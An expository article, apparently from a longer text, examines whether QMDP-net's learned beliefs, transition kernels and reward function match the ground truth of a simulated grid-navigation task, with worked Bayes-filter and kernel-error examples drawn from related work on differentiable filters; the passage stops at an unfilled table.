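# Checking the learned beliefs, transition model and reward function of a differentiable planning network against ground truth

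## What is inside a differentiable planning network, and what is its ground truth?

A differentiable planning network is a neural network whose layers carry out the steps of a planning algorithm. Unlike most networks that choose actions, it has parts with fixed jobs. One part estimates the state of the world, another models how actions change that state, a third assigns rewards, and a planner uses all three to choose an action. The designer writes the planning algorithm, and the network learns the model during training. Every step is differentiable, meaning that a small change to any number inside the network has a computable effect on the output, so a training procedure can adjust all the parts together from examples of good behaviour.

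Because the parts are labelled, we can ask whether the one labelled "transition model" holds a correct model of transitions, which we can't ask of an ordinary network. Nobody could answer exactly for a robot in a real building, but in a simulator the true transitions are known because the simulator's programmer wrote them. Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *QMDP-Net*, built a network with all of these parts, trained it on simulated navigation, and published pictures of its learned beliefs and transitions beside the true ones.

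### A robot with a map and no position

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map of the corridors but does not know where it is on the map. When it tries to move to the next intersection, it sometimes stays put or goes too far, and its sensors sometimes register a corner where there is a corridor.

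If the robot could observe its position, its problem would be a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states (here, positions on the map), a set of actions, a transition model T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot tries to maximize its total reward over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

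In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the robot cannot see the state directly. It receives an observation instead, and an observation model Z(s, o) gives the probability of each observation o in each state s. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would have to do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so it needs some memory of what it has done and sensed. It could store the whole history, but a belief b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, is enough. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once the robot has computed its belief properly, no further detail of the past would add anything about the present state. A single best guess would not be enough, because the robot in their example might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, and a sensible next move has to take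 account of both.

The rule for keeping a belief up to date is the Bayes filter. It has two steps, one for the action a and one for the observation o:

b′(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

b″(s′) = η Z(s′, o) b′(s′)

For each position the robot could have come from, the first step multiplies the old belief in that position by the probability that the action leads from it to the new position. The sum of these products is the predicted belief in the new position. The second step multiplies this prediction by the probability that the sensors would give the actual reading there, which raises the belief in positions where the reading is likely, relative to the rest. The factor η rescales the result so that the probabilities again sum to one.

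Kaelbling and colleagues give a case small enough to check by hand. Four cells lie in a row, numbered from west to east, and cell 3 is the goal. The robot observes the goal only when it stands there, and gets the same reading in each of the other three cells. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the robot west. If a move would take the robot off the end of the row, it stays where it is. The belief starts at one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After one step east, the prediction puts 0.067 on cell 1, 0.3 on cell 2, 0.333 on the goal and 0.3 on cell 4. The robot does not observe the goal, which rules out cell 3, and rescaling gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. A second step east with the same reading gives 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Most of the probability is now on the east end, although each reading was compatible with three of the four cells.

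Beliefs can also spread out again. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) adapts an example from earlier work in which a robot moves along a circular corridor with three identical doors. The robot works out its position after two door readings, then becomes less certain of it because the length of its next move is uncertain and the move ends at a plain stretch of wall.

### Value iteration and the QMDP shortcut

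Once the robot has a belief, it still has to choose an action. For the easier problem, in which it can observe its position, value iteration computes the best choice by repeating two lines:

Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Vₖ(s′)

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Qₖ(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. V(s) is the value of the best action in s. If all values start at zero, only actions that earn an immediate reward have nonzero values after the first round. Each further round spreads the effect of a reward one step further across the map, so a goal twenty moves away doesn't affect a cell's value until about the twentieth round.

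Doing the same for a POMDP means assigning values to beliefs, of which there are infinitely many. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, review how bad this gets: exact planning over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, a degree of difficulty for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm, and over an unlimited number of steps the problem is undecidable. Practical planners approximate. One of the cheapest approximations is QMDP, from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It runs value iteration as if the state were visible, and then averages the results over the belief:

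q(a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to being in the cell just west of the goal and 0.4 to being in the cell just east of it, and that moving towards the goal is worth 10 and moving away is worth 4. Then q(east) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 and q(west) is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, so the robot goes east.

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting with full knowledge of one's position, so averaging these values treats all uncertainty as if it would vanish after a single step. *Value-Function Approximations* proves that a QMDP update never gives a lower value than the exact update, so any error is an overestimate. The calculation also gives no value to finding out where one is, because it treats the position as known from the next step onward.

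Spaan illustrates the second defect with a toy problem in which the first action leads with equal probability to one of two states that look identical. Taking a certain action twice returns the robot to the same state but gives it a reading that distinguishes the two cases along the way, so it then knows which of the remaining actions leads to the reward. QMDP gives the robot no reason to make this detour. The approximation is still used, and Tan and Xu (2026) prove in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* that its error shrinks geometrically with the number of steps of genuine belief planning a planner performs before falling back on QMDP. QMDP-net performs no such steps, so its error is not reduced in this way.

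### The parts of QMDP-net

On a grid map, these formulas become operations that image-processing networks already perform. A convolution slides a small table of weights, the kernel, across an image and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Max-pooling keeps the largest of several numbers.

*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) points out that one round of value iteration on a grid is a convolution followed by a max-pooling step. Its networks plan by repeating these two steps with a learned reward map and learned transition kernels. They assume the agent's position is known. QMDP-net extends the design to a hidden position by placing a learned Bayes filter before the planner.

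QMDP-net receives each task as an image with three channels and one pixel per grid cell. The first channel marks the obstacles, the second marks the goal, and the third holds the initial belief. At every time step, the network also receives the robot's last action and current sensor reading, and it outputs the next action. The belief is an image throughout, and each pixel's brightness represents the probability that the robot is in that cell.

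The filter applies five 3×3 kernels, one per action, to the belief image to produce five predicted beliefs, then selects the one for the action the robot took. These filter kernels are the network's first copy of the transition model. A softmax makes the nine weights in each kernel positive and makes them sum to one, so each kernel is a probability distribution over displacements (staying in place or moving to one of the eight surrounding cells). The filter's transition model has only 45 weights, so all of them can be printed beside the true values.

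The observation step uses the map to predict what the sensors would register in each cell. A small convolutional network takes the map and outputs, for every cell, the probability of each of 17 internal observation types. A second small network converts the real sensor reading into weights over those 17 types, a conversion that Karkus and colleagues call "soft indexing". The weighted sum of the probabilities gives one number per cell, which expresses how well that cell accounts for the reading. The filter multiplies the predicted belief by these numbers, cell by cell, and rescales the result.

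The planner uses another convolutional network to turn the map and goal into five reward images, one per action. Five more 3×3 kernels, the planner kernels, hold the second copy of the transition model. The planner then runs K rounds of value iteration, where K is three times the side of the grid (54 for an 18×18 map). Each round applies a convolution with the same planner kernels, adds the reward images and takes the maximum over actions. Finally, the planner follows the QMDP rule, weighting the resulting Q images by the belief image and summing each one to get five action values.

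The filter's kernels and the planner's kernels both represent where the robot ends up when it tries to move, but they are applied in opposite directions. The filter computes the new belief in a cell from the cells the robot may have come from, whereas the planner computes a cell's value from the cells the robot may go to. Written as weights on neighbouring pixels, a correct filter kernel and a correct planner kernel for "east" are therefore mirror images, and one must be reversed before they are compared. Even then the two need not match, because Karkus and colleagues left them free to differ after finding that shared weights sometimes gave worse policies.

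The robot moves at most one cell at a time, so a 3×3 kernel is large enough to cover every move. But in the real task, moving east has a different result when a wall is in the way. The network applies the same kernel everywhere on the map, so no setting of the forty-five numbers can match the true transition model. The reward and observation networks, which do have access to the map, have to compensate for the mismatch.

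*The output layer.* A final softmax layer converts the five action values into probabilities for the robot's five real actions. The network separates its internal actions and observations from the real ones so that it can also handle tasks where they differ, though one of the conference's reviewers, in the NIPS reviews of *QMDP-Net* (2017), could not see why it did not simply use the same ones. In a grasping task that Karkus and colleagues also tried, the gripper's touch sensors have 64 possible readings and the internal model has only 16, and a robot that moves continuously would need a similar translation into grid moves. In the filter, the real action selects the kernel directly, so the kernel for "north" is the one used after a northward move. In the planner, the third internal action need not be the robot's third action, or any single real action, because the output layer can rearrange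 and mix the values.

### Training on actions alone

Karkus and colleagues trained the network by imitation. For each of 10,000 random maps, they wrote down the true POMDP, solved it with the ordinary QMDP algorithm, ran the resulting policy in the simulator, and kept the actions and observations if the robot reached the goal. They collected five demonstrations per map, with different starts, goals and initial beliefs.

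The network was trained to predict the expert's next action. The loss was the cross-entropy, which at each step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the expert's action. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training is end-to-end, meaning that it adjusts all the network's weights together to reduce this loss. The error in the predicted action passes back through the output layer and the QMDP average, then splits into two branches. One goes through the Q values to the planner kernels and the reward network, and the other goes through the belief to the filter kernels and the observation network.

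The loss contains no information about which part of the network caused an error. If the expert went east and the network preferred west, the belief, the rewards or the transitions could be wrong, and any change that makes "east" more likely lowers the loss. The training data include the initial belief but no later beliefs, true positions or rewards. The initial belief is the third channel of the input image, and the filter uses it unchanged.

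Two details of the training procedure particularly affect the filter. The first round of training used only the first four steps of each demonstration, because predictions get harder as more belief updates precede them. The second round used the full trajectories, up to 100 steps long. In both rounds, the error signal propagated back through at most four time steps. Training could therefore correct a faulty belief update only through the few actions that followed it, even if its effects lasted much longer.

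### The 18×18 grid and its true values

The learned parts were inspected on a single task, a stochastic 18×18 grid. Each cell is an obstacle with probability 0.25. The robot can move in four directions or stay, and a move fails with probability 0.2, leaving the robot where it is. Four binary sensors, one for each direction, detect obstacles in the neighbouring cells. Each errs independently with probability 0.1, so all four are right about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). The initial belief is uniform over a random portion of the free cells that includes the true starting cell, and this portion can range from that cell alone to every free cell. The true reward is −0.1 for every step, +20 for reaching the goal and −10 for bumping into an obstacle.

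These few numbers are the ground truth, which exists because the experimenters chose them. The instructions in *Implementation of the NIPS 2017 paper* show that the released code takes the movement and sensor probabilities as two options on the command that generates the data. The rest of the true model follows from these probabilities and the map.

| Part | Form inside QMDP-net | True counterpart in the grid task |
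|---|---|---|
| Belief | An 18×18 image, updated at each step | The output of a Bayes filter that uses the true probabilities on the same actions and readings |
| Filter kernel | Five 3×3 kernels | In open space, 0.8 on the intended cell and 0.2 on the present one |
| Planner kernel | Five separate 3×3 kernels | The same probabilities |
| Observation model | 17 images computed from the map | The obstacles around each cell, with a 0.1 chance of error per direction |
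| Reward function | Five images computed from the map and goal | −0.1, +20 and −10 |

A learned belief should be compared with what an ideal reasoner could conclude from the same evidence, rather than with the robot's true position. The simulator records exactly which cell the robot occupies, but even a perfect filter could not be certain of the cell, because the readings are noisy and many cells look alike. If the ideal belief is split evenly between two corridors, a network that puts all its probability on one of them has made an error, even if the robot is in that corridor.

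The network receives none of this ground truth because of the problem it is meant to solve. Karkus and colleagues assume a robot that has building maps but no model of its own motion, sensors or objective, and they want a policy that works in buildings it has not encountered. Such a robot could watch an expert drive but could not look up its own rate of wheel slip. Withholding the ground truth also makes the inspection more informative. If the experimenters had trained the filter on true beliefs, a match would show only that the filter can copy a target. Without that training, a match has to come from the structure of the network and the demands of the task.

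The network does receive information about the true model indirectly, through the expert's actions. The expert computed them from the true POMDP with QMDP, the same algorithm that the network contains. One NIPS reviewer suspected that this gave QMDP-net an unfair advantage over the other architectures in the comparison. A QMDP-net with the true model in its parts would choose nearly the same actions as the expert, apart from differences involving walls, so the true model was close to a solution of the training problem. The demonstrations therefore did not rule out the true model, even where the learned parts differ from it.

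Karkus and colleagues describe their aim as "a good policy rather than a 'correct' model". They argue that the correct transitions, observations and rewards would be ideal only if the planner using them were exact. QMDP is approximate and does not account for the value of information, but a suitably incorrect model might compensate for this. When they inspected the trained network, they found a filter that they judged reasonable, but the learned transitions and rewards did not match the task's own.

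## Does the learned filter hold the right beliefs?

Karkus and colleagues checked QMDP-net's filter by comparing its beliefs with those of the exact Bayes filter, run on the same episode. Any difference therefore comes from what the network learned or from what its kernels cannot represent.

A learned filter can be checked for closeness to the exact belief and for calibration. When a calibrated filter assigns probability 0.8 to a cell, the robot is in that cell on 80 per cent of such occasions. A calibrated filter can still be far from the exact belief. A third check is whether the planner's choices depend on the belief, since a policy can make poor use of even an exact one.

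### One episode on the 18×18 grid

The published comparison is a figure with four rows of images and one column per time step. The top row shows the map, the goal and the robot's real position. The rows below show the exact belief, the learned belief and the difference between the two.

At step 0 the belief is uniform over about half of the state space. The robot stays still for two steps while it takes readings. The belief is still widely spread, but most of it lies to the right of the goal, so the robot moves left at step 3. It stays still again at step 4, and by then the belief is narrow enough for the robot to head towards the goal. Karkus and colleagues conclude that the network learned "a reasonable filter for state estimation in a noisy environment".

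They base this on one episode, which they judged by eye. They don't report a distance between the two beliefs or an average over episodes, although they had 500 test maps and a simulator that could have supplied the exact belief at every step.

The episode is also a limited test of the filter. The match at step 0 is automatic, because the network copies its initial belief from the input. In three of the four updates, the robot stays still. Staying still never fails in this task, so the true transition step leaves the belief unchanged, and the figure tests a kernel for an actual move only once. The figure mostly tests whether the observation model can narrow down a belief spread over half the map using noisy sensors. It also covers only four updates, while QMDP-net took 23.9 steps on average to finish this task, and the first round of training had concentrated on the first four steps.

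### Measuring the distance between two beliefs

A corridor of three cells can illustrate a numerical comparison. The robot's belief is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so it is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 2. It tries to move one cell right, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. Its sensor then detects a wall ahead, which has probability 0.9 in cell 3 and 0.1 in each of the other two.

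The exact filter first applies the move, which gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). It multiplies these numbers by the probabilities of the reading to get (0.01, 0.05, 0.36), then divides by their sum, 0.42, to get (0.024, 0.119, 0.857). The table compares this result with two filters that have the right observation model but the wrong success rate for moves.

| Assumed success rate | Belief after the move | Belief after the reading | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
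|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.024, 0.119, 0.857) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.059, 0.147, 0.794) | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| 1.0 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.043 | infinite |

For an exact belief p and a learned belief q, the last two columns are:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₛ |p(s) − q(s)|

KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s))

Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one belief into the other. A misplaced probability of 0.05 counts the same wherever it lies. In a QMDP planner, a wrong belief can shift the averaged value of an action by at most the total variation times the range of that action's Q values. If those values range over 20 units, a total variation of 0.063 changes the average by at most 1.26.

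KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, so it is large when a filter gives almost no probability to a place where the robot may well be. The filter in the last row assumes that moves never fail. It is the better of the two wrong filters by total variation, but its KL divergence is infinite because it gives cell 1 a probability of zero when the true figure is 0.024. This error also matters in practice, because the filter multiplies that zero by the probability of each later reading, so no reading can correct it. QMDP-net's softmax keeps every kernel weight above zero, so its filter kernels can make a failed move very unlikely but not impossible.

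The filter in the middle row doubles the chance of a failed move, a large error in a motion model, but its final belief looks about right, mostly because of the sensor reading. Before the reading, the total variation distance was 0.1. If the sensor had been right 99 per cent of the time instead of 90, the distance after the reading would have been 0.008, too small to see in a plot. Informative observations override the prediction, so a close match between beliefs is weak evidence that the kernel behind the prediction is right.

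With the same kernel, the distance would have grown to 0.118 if the sensor had registered no wall, because that reading leaves cells 1 and 2 both plausible and the two filters disagree about their odds by a factor of two. Averaged over the possible readings, weighted by how often each occurs, the KL divergence still falls from 0.046 nats before the reading to 0.032 after it. But a single episode might contain mostly readings that make the filter look better or worse than it is, so judging the filter requires an average over many episodes.

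Conversely, a correct kernel can give a wrong belief near a wall. Suppose the belief is (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the robot tries to move right again. If it is in cell 3, it hits the wall and stays there, so the exact prediction is (0, 0.1, 0.9). QMDP-net applies the same kernel in every cell, and a kernel with the true success rate of 0.8 would move 0.4 of the probability into the wall. Even if the observation network then gave wall cells a probability of zero, rescaling the rest would produce (0, 0.167, 0.833). This differs from the exact prediction by 0.067, about the same error as the filter with the wrong success rate.

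Each belief is the starting point for the next update, so it also matters how long an error lasts. Tan and Xu prove that, under certain conditions, the effect of a wrong starting belief on a Bayes filter shrinks at a geometric rate, and errors then add up over time without compounding. One condition is that every state has some minimum chance of leading to the same set of next states. A robot that moves one cell at a time does not meet this condition, because opposite corners of the map have no next cell in common. A wrong kernel also adds new error at every step. Tan and Xu consider the error of learned differentiable filters, including QMDP-net's, difficult to control. Only measurement could establish how far QMDP-net's belief has drifted by step 20.

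### Averages over many sequences

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) made this kind of averaged comparison for transformers. One task was to track the state of a hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions or rewards, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces noisy symbols. Every sequence came from a newly drawn model with five states and five symbols, and began with an encoding of that model's transition and observation probabilities. The transformer was therefore given the model and had to learn the filtering calculation, whereas QMDP-net has the calculation built in and has to learn the model.

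Over 2,000 sequences the transformer had not seen in training, the average KL divergence from the exact answer was 0.00011 nats, and the average total variation was 0.018. These figures are not quite consistent, because by Pinsker's inequality total variation cannot exceed the square root of half the KL divergence, which is about 0.007 here. Either figure would still indicate a much closer match than in the corridor.

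Two features of their method would carry over to inspecting QMDP-net. They trained on sequences of 20 observations but also evaluated on 30 and 50, because a network might learn a calculation that works only up to the length it was trained on. Their main score was entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, but they also checked the full distributions, because a belief concentrated on the wrong corridor has the same entropy as one equally concentrated on the right corridor.

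An exact belief is practical to compute for five states, or for the 324 cells of an 18×18 grid. For larger problems, *Neural Bayesian Filtering* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2025) compresses the belief into a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, and approximates the Bayes update on it. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026), by Solinas and several of the same co-authors, builds a planner on this filter and describes a way the filter can fail. If a very informative reading arrives when the belief is far from those in training, the approximation can lose nearly all the states that are still possible and never recover. According to the paper, this happens only in extreme cases. Such failures would barely change an average over ordinary episodes, so an evaluation should report the largest errors as well as the mean.

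### What other filters learned about noise

A filter's belief can also be traced to the models that produce it. In *Differentiable Particle Filters*, Jonschkowski, Rastogi and Brock (2018) trained a filter that represents the belief as weighted guesses, or particles, instead of a grid of probabilities. A motion model shifts each particle with some random variation, and a measurement model weights each particle by how well it fits the camera image. The training signal was the robot's true position, which QMDP-net never receives.

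In the simulated mazes, the experimenters knew how much noise they had added to the robot's record of its own movement. A motion model trained separately learned the correct amount. After end-to-end training, the motion model overestimated the noise, yet the filter located the robot more accurately than one made of separately trained parts. The measurement models were also "not accurate but effective". Roboticists who tune filters by hand had already found that exaggerating uncertainty helps. When the filter assumes more noise, its particles spread more widely, so some are likely to be near the true position even if the models are slightly wrong.

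Jonschkowski and colleagues also changed the robot's behaviour between training and testing, using one policy that wandered towards open space and another that took the shortest path to a random goal. They counted an estimate as an error if it missed the true position by more than the robot's average step. The particle filter had an error rate of 5 per cent when trained on wandering and tested on shortest paths, and 26 per cent when trained on shortest paths and tested on wandering. Its average was about 15 per cent, compared with about 84 per cent for an LSTM, a general-purpose recurrent network with no built-in Bayes filter. The LSTM had done well under the policy it was trained on.

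The LSTM had learned to infer the robot's position from its actions. For instance, if the robot drives faster in long hallways, its speed is a clue to its location, but only while it keeps driving that way. The particle filter and QMDP-net's filter cannot use this clue, because in a Bayes filter an action only shifts the belief. The published episode does not test this, since its robot follows the network's own policy.

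Kloss, Martius and Bohg (2020), in *How to Train Your Differentiable Filter*, measured the mismatch between learned and true noise. They used three Kalman filters, which represent the belief as a single bell curve, and one particle filter to track a red disc that moved among 30 other discs and sometimes disappeared behind them. They had set the random variation in the disc's motion themselves, so they could compute the Bhattacharyya distance between it and the learned version. For two distributions p and q, this distance is −ln ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they overlap less.

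| Filter | True motion noise constant; one learned level of sensor noise | True motion noise constant; learned sensor noise varies with the image | True motion noise varies with the disc's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman | 0.121 | 0.002 | 0.402 |
| Unscented Kalman | 0.161 | 0.013 | 0.391 |
| Monte Carlo unscented Kalman | 0.152 | 0.006 | 0.464 |
| Particle | 0.435 | 0.280 | 0.787 |

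Only the sensor model changed between the first two columns, yet the learned motion model became far more accurate, by a factor of 60 for the extended Kalman filter. A filter with one fixed level of sensor noise cannot represent that the disc is sometimes hidden, so it tracks badly. Kloss and colleagues suggest that it then needs extra motion noise to compensate. QMDP-net also learns its filter kernels and observation network together, so an error in the kernels could originate in the observation network.

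A filter can perform better with a less accurate noise model. In a test where the true noise was constant, Kloss and colleagues also let the filters learn motion noise that varied from place to place. For the extended Kalman filter, the distance between the learned and true noise rose from 0.002 to 0.033. It rose for the other three filters too, but all four gave slightly higher likelihood to the disc's true states. This was probably because the disc happened to be hidden more often near the centre of the image, and the filters assumed more motion noise there, which made them suitably less certain. The learned motion noise reflected a real feature of the task, but one that belonged in a different part of the filter.

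*Differentiable Filtering for Inertial Odometry* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that the value of training components jointly depends on the component and the task, and that each component therefore needs its own evaluation.

### Accurate or merely calibrated

A calibrated filter can still give little information about the robot's position. Suppose the corridor robot's filter ignored the sensor and always reported (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) after the first move. Over many runs from the same starting belief, the robot would be in cell 3 40 per cent of the time, so the report would be perfectly calibrated. But whenever the sensor registers a wall, the exact filter gives that cell a probability of 0.857. Calibration is easier to check than agreement with the exact belief, because it requires only a record of the robot's true positions, whereas computing the exact belief requires the true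 model.

A filter can also locate its target well and be badly calibrated. Kloss and colleagues tested their filters on camera recordings from a moving car. An extended Kalman filter with hand-tuned noise had an average tracking error of 9.67, and one with constant noise levels learned end-to-end had 9.70. The negative log likelihood, which rises steeply when a filter assigns low uncertainty to a wrong estimate, was 304.4 for the hand-tuned filter and 39.5 for the learned one. The hand-tuned filter was about as accurate as the learned one but greatly underestimated its uncertainty.

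The choice of loss affects how well a learned filter estimates uncertainty. In the disc experiments, filters trained on squared tracking error overestimated motion noise, while those trained on the likelihood of the true state estimated uncertainty much better. QMDP-net's loss contains neither quantity, so it penalizes an overconfident belief only when that belief lowers the predicted probability of the expert's action.

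Calibration is a particular problem when a neural network interprets the sensor readings. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, feed an image classifier's probabilities into a Bayes filter with known dynamics, and show that the resulting belief is exact if the classifier is. Real classifiers are often overconfident or underconfident. Schäfers and colleagues therefore rescale the classifier's confidence after training, then discard or down-weight its least confident predictions, which made their planner more robust to corrupted images. In QMDP-net, the soft-indexing network similarly interprets sensor readings, but training does not separately correct its confidence.

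### Does the planner use the belief?

QMDP-net's planner always uses the belief to weight the Q values when it averages them, but some errors in the belief do not affect the actions. If two cells have the same Q values, probability can move from one to the other without changing any action value. The training signal reaches the filter only through the actions, so it cannot correct such errors, and the success rate does not reveal them either.

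In one experiment, Karkus and colleagues replaced the filter with an LSTM that passed its own estimate of the belief to the planner. On the stochastic 18×18 grid, the success rate fell from 98.8 per cent to 23.8 per cent, so the built-in filter was evidently crucial there. On Hallway2, a small navigation problem with very noisy movement, the success rate hardly changed, from 82.9 per cent with the Bayes filter to 82.8 per cent with the LSTM, although the LSTM version took 90 steps on average instead of 64. The experiment does not show whether the LSTM version did worse because its beliefs were poor or because the network was harder to train. Distinguishing the two would require a trial with the exact belief in place of the learned one.

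Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, kept the filter fixed and varied only the encoding that turned its belief into an input for a policy that learned by trial and error. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot hunts a target that hides in one of two dens, and entering either of two other dens ends the episode. The two possible layouts are mirror images with the same mean and covariance, so a policy that receives only those statistics cannot tell the safe dens from the dangerous ones, however good the filter is.

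The exact belief is known in another of their tasks, in which the policy has to name a hidden whole number between 1 and 50 from noisy hints. The hints are always odd if the number is odd and even if it is even, so the exact belief rules out every second number. When Gupta and colleagues trained the encoder and the policy together on reward alone, no encoder exceeded 57 per cent success. Three encoders that process the particles as a set reached 87 per cent after separate training to predict the probability of each number. Training an encoder to reconstruct the belief raised one of the three from 22 to 62 per cent here, but gave no consistent benefit across the rest.

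QMDP-net passes all 324 probabilities to its planner, so it does not have this bottleneck. It discards information at the next stage, when the QMDP rule reduces the probabilities to five averages.

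## Does the learned transition model match the true dynamics?

A filter can produce good beliefs from a poor transition model, so the learned kernels need to be compared directly with the true transition probabilities. Karkus and colleagues published this comparison for the network they trained on the stochastic 18×18 grid. Their figure has a column for each of the five actions. From top to bottom, its rows show the true transition probabilities, the learned filter kernels and the learned planner kernels.

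The two learned rows differ, although both represent the same motion. In the planner, the learned kernels also don't match the true kernels in the same columns. Karkus and colleagues explain that the model's internal actions are "learned abstractions" of the robot's real ones. They give no error figures and don't report whether the planner's mismatch would disappear if its actions were reordered.

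### Swapped labels

Suppose the planner has learned the right model with two labels swapped. The robot's action 1 is "left" and its action 2 is "right", but internal action 1 has the kernel and the reward image for moving right, and internal action 2 has those for moving left. In each cell, value iteration takes the largest of the five Q values, which is the same in any order, so the swap leaves V unchanged in every round. The QMDP rule then produces five correct action values, two of them in each other's place. The output layer turns these values, q, into probabilities for the real actions:

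p = softmax(W q)

W is a 5×5 table of learned weights. If its row for "left" takes the value of internal action 2 and its row for "right" takes the value of internal action 1, the network behaves exactly as it would with the correct labels. The five actions can be ordered in 120 ways that all give the same training loss, and the random initial weights probably determine which one a network learns.

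The robot's real action selects the filter kernel, so the filter, unlike the planner, can't learn its kernels in a different action order. If "left" and "right" were swapped, the filter would shift the belief left whenever the robot moved right, and no later layer would correct it. Filter kernels can therefore be compared with the truth column by column, but planner kernels have to be matched to real actions first.

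A raw error number shows how much this matters. The usual measure adds up the squared differences over all actions a and all nine displacements d:

E = Σₐ Σ_d (T(a, d) − T̂(a, d))²

The true kernel for "left" has 0.8 on the left cell and 0.2 on the present one. The swapped kernel has 0.8 on the right cell instead, so it is wrong by 0.8 in two cells, and its squared error is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. This is large, since the squared error between two kernels is at most 2. The kernel for "right" contributes the same amount, so the total is 2.56. Yet the planner's model is perfect apart from its action labels, and the error falls to 0 once they are matched.

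One can match the internal kernels to the true ones by computing the squared error between each possible pair, then choosing the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total error. With five actions, there are only 120 pairings, so a computer can try them all. For larger sets, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) uses this algorithm to align a model's hidden states with reference labels for the same conversation. If the two sets differ in size, its method pads the matching table with zeros and leaves the surplus labels unmatched. This would also work for a planner with more internal actions than real ones.

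The best pairing always makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because it is the one with the lowest error. The output layer's weights, W, provide an independent check. If kernel 1 looks most like "right" and W also passes its value to "right", a swapped label explains the mismatch, but if W passes its value to "up", the kernel is wrong. W may also blend several internal actions into one real action, in which case no pairing is fully correct. The published figure does not include W, but Karkus and colleagues released code with a trained network for the deterministic 10×10 grid, so anyone can read both the kernels and W from it.

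Matching can also hide an experimenter's mistake. Someone who forgot that the filter and planner kernels are mirror images would find left swapped with right and up swapped with down, for a total error of 5.12. Relabelling the four moves would reduce the error to zero and make the mistake look like a finding about the network. The filter's labels should therefore stay as they are.

The matching problem is larger in more recent systems. Latent action models learn codes for actions from pairs of successive observations, and their users hope that the codes will correspond to the true actions (*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, 2025). In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) learn a POMDP from a long record of random actions and the resulting observations, so the states have no labels. Their first stage recovers,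 for each action and observation, the matrix P O T P⁻¹, where O and T are the observation and transition matrices and P is an unknown invertible matrix. The entries of this product can't be compared with true probabilities until a second stage has estimated P, and even then some states may be impossible to tell apart with any data. QMDP-net avoids this difficulty because the map and the initial belief tie each of its states to a grid cell.

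### One kernel for every cell

Even with the right labels, the kernels can't fully match the task's dynamics, because they are the same in every cell and so ignore walls. The true kernels in the published figure must therefore be the ones for open space.

Collins and Kurniawati write in *Locally-Connected Interrelated Network* that the assumption that motion is the same everywhere does not hold in general, and that compensating for it through the learned rewards reduces performance. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) identifies the same restriction in value iteration networks and replaces the shared kernel with one computed from the map.

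The restriction forces some error on the model, which we can calculate for a simple case. If obstacles fill a quarter of the cells and we ignore the edges of the map, an obstacle blocks the way east from about a quarter of the free cells. A robot that tries to move east from one of those cells always stays put. The table gives the squared error of two possible kernels for "east".

| Probability of moving east | Probability of staying | Error in open cells | Error in blocked cells | Average error |
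|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

The second kernel is the average of the true kernels, weighted three quarters for open cells and one quarter for blocked cells. This average minimizes the mean squared error, so no shared kernel can have an error below 0.24. Compared with the true open-space kernel in the figure, however, the second kernel would look wrong and the first would look perfect, even though the first is further from the full dynamics. A difference between the learned kernel and the plotted one may therefore be a reasonable response to walls.

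How far training pushes the kernels in this direction depends on which moves affect the loss. The expert tries to avoid walls. In a similar 10×10 grid in *Partially Observable Planning and Learning for Systems with Non-Uniform Dynamics* (Collins and Kurniawati, 2019), the expert hit an obstacle on 6.8 per cent of its steps. But the filter has to move the whole belief, including the probability in cells where a wall would have blocked the move, so walls affect the filter far more often than the robot hits them.

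### Moves that never fail

Collins and Kurniawati also printed the numbers in one planner kernel. They had trained QMDP-net on their stochastic 10×10 grid with the released code, as a baseline for a network of their own. This is the kernel for "move south", with the robot's present position in the middle:

| | West | Same column | East |
|---|---|---|---|
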